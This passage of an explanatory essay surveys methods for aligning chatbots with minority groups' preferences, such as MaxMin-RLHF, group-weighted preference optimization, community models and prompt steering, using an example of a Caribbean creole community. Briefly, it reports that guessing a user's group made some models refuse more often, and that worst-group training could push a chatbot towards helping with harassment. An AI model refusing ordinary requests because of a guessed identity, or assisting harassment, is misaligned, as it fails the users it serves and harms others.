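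maximise: (lowest group average of r) − β × (distance from the original chatbot)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's replies the lowest average score, then trains the chatbot to raise that score. To see the effect in the aunt example, suppose a group's score is simply the percentage of its members who get the reply they prefer:

| What the chatbot suggests | Majority | Community | Everyone |
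| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always x | 80% | 30% | 79% |
| Always y | 20% | 70% | 21% |
| x and y equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| x to the majority, y to the community | 80% | 70% | 80% |

A chatbot that doesn't know who is asking can do no better for the worst-served group than an even mix. Out of 1,000 people, four more community members would then get the reply they prefer, but 294 fewer people in the majority would get theirs. The method in the last row is better for the community and no worse for the majority, but the chatbot has to know which group each user belongs to.

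Another problem is that the actual method uses reward scores instead of percentages, and Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Suppose the majority's model scores x at +0.69 and y at −0.69, while the community's scores x at −0.42 and y at +0.42. Without the penalty, the method again gives an even mix. Lowering both of the community's scores by one point wouldn't change the choices its model predicts, but the method would now give y about 95 per cent of the time. Developers need to put the groups' scores on a common scale before comparing them, and there's no obviously neutral way to do it.

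Chakraborty and colleagues compared their chatbots with the model they started from, using GPT-4 as the judge. On three pairs of simulated groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 56 to 60 per cent of comparisons by the smaller group's standards. A chatbot trained on pooled data won 45 or 46 per cent when that group was outnumbered ten to one. However, MaxMin-RLHF was apparently trained on evenly split groups, and the pooled-data chatbot won 52 to 54 per cent with an even split. Each test had only 50 prompts, so a difference of a few points could easily be chance.

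Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid the problem of the zero point. They skip the reward model and measure each group's loss, which is how badly the chatbot predicts that group's choices. The loss depends only on differences between replies. They also put the group's name in the prompt, so that one model can learn to answer groups differently. After each comparison, the algorithm adjusts the weight of the group it came from:

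new weight = old weight × e^(η × loss × N / N_group)

Here η is a small step size, N is the number of comparisons in the dataset and N_group is the number from that group. The algorithm then rescales the weights to add up to 1, and groups with larger weights have more influence on the chatbot. For a community with 2 per cent of the data, N / N_group is 50. This factor keeps the majority's preferences from overwhelming the community's, but it also magnifies the effect of any careless answer.

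Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Compared with the standard version, it improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The team treated each country's most common answer as the preferred one, so the model learned nothing about disagreement within a country. The AmericasBarometer could supply similar survey data for Haiti and Jamaica.

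A group's loss can also be high just because its members disagree with one another. In the aunt example, even a perfect prediction leaves a loss of 0.61 for the community and 0.50 for the majority. The algorithm could therefore keep giving the community more weight even when the predictions can't be improved.

### When the group is very small

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF worked poorly until the smaller group supplied about 20 per cent of the data. Their alternative assumes that groups value the same qualities in different proportions:

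r_group(reply) = w₁ × trait₁(reply) + w₂ × trait₂(reply) + …

The model learns to recognise the traits from everyone's comparisons, so it needs the smaller group's data only to estimate that group's weights, w. The table shows how well the chatbots satisfied the smaller group in two tests; higher scores are better. A chatbot trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

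| Smaller group's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not reported | Not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing traits helped most when the group was small, as a creole-speaking community would be, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics once the group reached 15 per cent. The researchers gave each simulated group a shared preference, such as short reviews or correct answers, which suits the trait-sharing method.

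Whether the method would work for a creole-speaking community depends on why its members prefer response y. If they prefer it for its warmth, the model can learn about warmth from the majority's data, and a few hundred comparisons might be enough to show that the community gives warmth more weight. If they prefer it because it fits local expectations about money within families, data from elsewhere may not contain that trait.

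### Combining community-trained models

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) describes a system that leaves the main chatbot unchanged and adds a small model for each community. Each small model starts as a general 7-billion-parameter model and continues training on text from its community. When a user asks a question, the small models write comments, m₁ to m_k, and the main chatbot uses them according to the aim:

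- For Overton pluralism, it summarises all the comments in one reply.
- For steerable pluralism, it selects the comment that best fits the requested perspective and bases its reply on that.
- For distributional pluralism, it estimates the probability of each answer separately after each comment, giving d₁ to d_k, and averages them with weights: d = w₁d₁ + … + w_k d_k.

In the aunt example, weighting each group by its share of the population gives an average of 79 per cent for x if the community is 2 per cent of the population. Pooling gives the same result, but here the developer can see and change the weights. Equal weights would give 55 per cent.

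The six small models in the standard set were trained on American news and Reddit posts. With them, ChatGPT matched the most common answer of various American groups on 56 per cent of survey questions, compared with 53 per cent on its own. Its answers also came closer to national survey results, most for the United States (26 per cent) and least for Nigeria (9 per cent). Adding a small model trained on descriptions of African culture brought the answers for Nigeria and Kenya another 7 per cent closer to the surveys, with little effect on those for other countries.

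A developer could add a small Jamaican model whose comments inform the main chatbot's replies, without retraining the chatbot, which is encouraging for the Caribbean. But the main chatbot's replies reflected only about half of the small models' comments, so a comment from the Jamaican model might not reach the user.

Finding enough text would also be difficult. The existing Jamaican and Guyanese collections are small and mostly unsuitable, since translated sentences and proverbs contain few opinions about current affairs or family quarrels. A developer could use English-language Jamaican newspapers and forums, but the model would represent Jamaicans who write English in public. A single model for the whole Caribbean would have more text, but it would merge Haitian views with Jamaican ones.

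*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes pursuing the Overton aim with fewer resources by training one small model to give several perspectives, without any community models. The model would still need examples of the community's views to learn from.

### Steering by prompt

The cheapest method is to tell the chatbot whose perspective to take. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a change in the answers doesn't prove that they now represent the group, and they propose measuring:

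improvement = distance from the group before steering − distance after steering

In the aunt example, suppose the chatbot suggests x 79 per cent of the time by default, which is 49 percentage points from the community's 30 per cent. When the developer names the community in the prompt, it suggests x 60 per cent of the time, which reduces the distance by 19 points to 30. The distance would also be 30 points if the chatbot never suggested x, but it would then be treating every member of the community as identical. Developers should check both how far the answers moved and whether they overshot the target.

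Describing or naming a group to a model has worked poorly in recent tests on groups within the United States. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing the whole demographic description in the prompt changed a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. The change did not reliably bring the answers closer to the group's real opinions, and descriptions of race worked worst. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found almost no significant effect from naming a group to a reward model. Naming a country may work better, since it brought GPT-4o's answers closer to national survey results on average in Tao and colleagues' tests.

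A model will probably match a group's preferences better when given real answers from the group than when given only the group's name. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists Group Preference Optimization among the methods that can adapt to a group with little context. This method adds a module that learns to predict a group's answers from a few of its earlier ones. It suits a community that can supply dozens of answers but not thousands, provided the community's preferences follow patterns found in the groups the module was trained on.

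### How well models know what communities prefer

Prompting can only work if the model already knows something about the community or can infer it from a description. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested this with 12,149 questions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a profile of a community, a post and about four replies, and had to pick the reply that the community liked most. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. In a separate task, the model saw how popular each reply was and had to identify the community.

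| Model | Picked the favourite reply | Identified the community |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 84% |
| Grok-4 | 37% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35% | 59% |

None of the 17 models tested picked the favourite more often than DeepSeek-V3. Models identified the community more easily, mostly from clues in the text. GPT-4o kept 92 per cent of its accuracy on that task without the popularity figures. A model might recognise a Jamaican discussion from its subject and vocabulary but fail to predict which answer Jamaicans would prefer.

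Accuracy was also lower for communities with fewer subscribers. More detailed descriptions helped, and models did best when given the community's conversations. Lin and Wei then trained a small model on the communities' preferences and found that it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a prompt describing their demographics did. This supports collecting real comparisons rather than writing a better prompt.

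The scores are only a rough measure of community preferences. Reddit shows a reply's upvotes minus its downvotes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate how many people had voted each way. An online community also differs from a language community, because a forum about Jamaica would probably include emigrants and tourists. Models released since those in the table are much stronger and may do better.

### Safety rules for every group

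Some of the preferences a chatbot follows should not depend on the group it serves. If members of one group wanted help harassing someone, a chatbot that refused them would get a low score from that group's reward model. Training for the worst-served group would then push the chatbot towards helping with the harassment.

Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to set safety limits on which answers count as reasonable and which perspectives a model may take. *Align AI to Our Aspirations* (2026), which criticizes training on averaged preferences, also notes that leading pluralistic frameworks accept the need for constraints. A developer could apply one safety rule to everyone and use group preferences only to choose among the replies that pass.

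A common rule is also more practical for a small community. Its 200 comparisons might include only a handful of dangerous requests, too few to teach a reward model when to refuse. And if the rule were looser for messages in Patois, anyone who wanted harmful help could write in Patois.

Applying one rule doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a model may follow it less reliably in a creole, as the commercial models did in Nawal and colleagues' Haitian Creole tests.

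### Guessing a user's group from dialect

The methods differ in whether the chatbot has to know a user's group, or at least which perspective to take, while answering:

| Method | Aim | Needs the group or perspective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaxMin-RLHF | A better result for the worst-served group | No |
| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Steerable | Yes |
| Community models, summarised | Overton | No |
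| Community models, one selected | Steerable | Yes |
| Community models, averaged over everyone | Distributional | No |
| Naming a group in the prompt | Steerable | Yes |

Wu and Bodhwani treat help for the worst-served group as a separate goal, because it need not preserve the range of people's opinions.

A chatbot could conveniently guess a user's group from the dialect of their message, but many of its guesses could be wrong when the group is small. A brief search found no test of a chatbot that chooses whose preferences to follow in this way, so the following example is also invented. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 users belong to the community and half of them write in the creole. A detector flags all 100, but it also flags 1 per cent of the 9,800 users outside the community, perhaps because they quote a song or write in a similar dialect. It would therefore flag 198 people, and only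 about half would belong to the community.

If the chatbot suggested y to everyone flagged and x to everyone else, 50 per cent of the community would get the reply they prefer, up from 30 per cent. The figure for the majority would fall only from 80 to 79.4 per cent. The best argument for using dialect is that, on these numbers, an unreliable guess would help the community as much as the even mix and leave almost no one else worse off.

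However, it does not help the half of the community who write in English. There may be many such people, judging by the students in Curaçao and Aruba. Real detectors may also make more mistakes than this one, especially with short messages or Jamaican spelled like English.

Guessing a user's nationality is intrusive too. A Haitian in Florida who asks for a recipe in Creole has not agreed to let a company record that guess. The guess could also make the model refuse more often, as some of the user biographies did in the MIT tests.

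### The stereotyping objection

People who share a dialect do not all want the same thing, so even a perfect detector would not reveal what each speaker prefers. In the aunt example, a chatbot that always suggested y to creole speakers would be wrong about the 30 per cent of the community who prefer x. With real groups, the model may not even know the majority view and may substitute a cliché. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models sometimes replaced the position they were told to take with a stereotype of the person they were playing. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) notes that describing a person in the prompt often fails to reproduce the variety of opinion within a group.

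One reply is that a chatbot must favour someone's preferences. If it ignores dialect and always suggests x, it is wrong about 70 per cent of the community. This is a good reason not to treat the majority's preferences as a neutral default, but it doesn't justify guessing an individual's preferences from the way they write.

Another reply is that developers can reduce the stereotyping. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) includes a test condition in which the prompt tells the model not to assume that one demographic attribute determines another. Such an instruction is easy to add, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. Training on the community's recorded choices, including its disagreements, addresses the cause more directly. According to *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026), even survey results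 describe how a group answered in the past and don't predict what an individual thinks.

A better solution is to use dialect only to infer what it indicates fairly directly. A message in Patois is good evidence that the user can read or speak Patois, but weak evidence about how they would treat an aunt. The chatbot could therefore use the message to choose the language of its reply, which the user could change, but not to adjust its advice.

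In its advice, the model could describe both x and y. The reply would be a few sentences longer, but the model would not have to guess who is asking, and the reply would also serve community members who write in English. Users who want a particular perspective could ask for it or save it as a setting. The developer would still have to learn from the community that y belongs in the reply.
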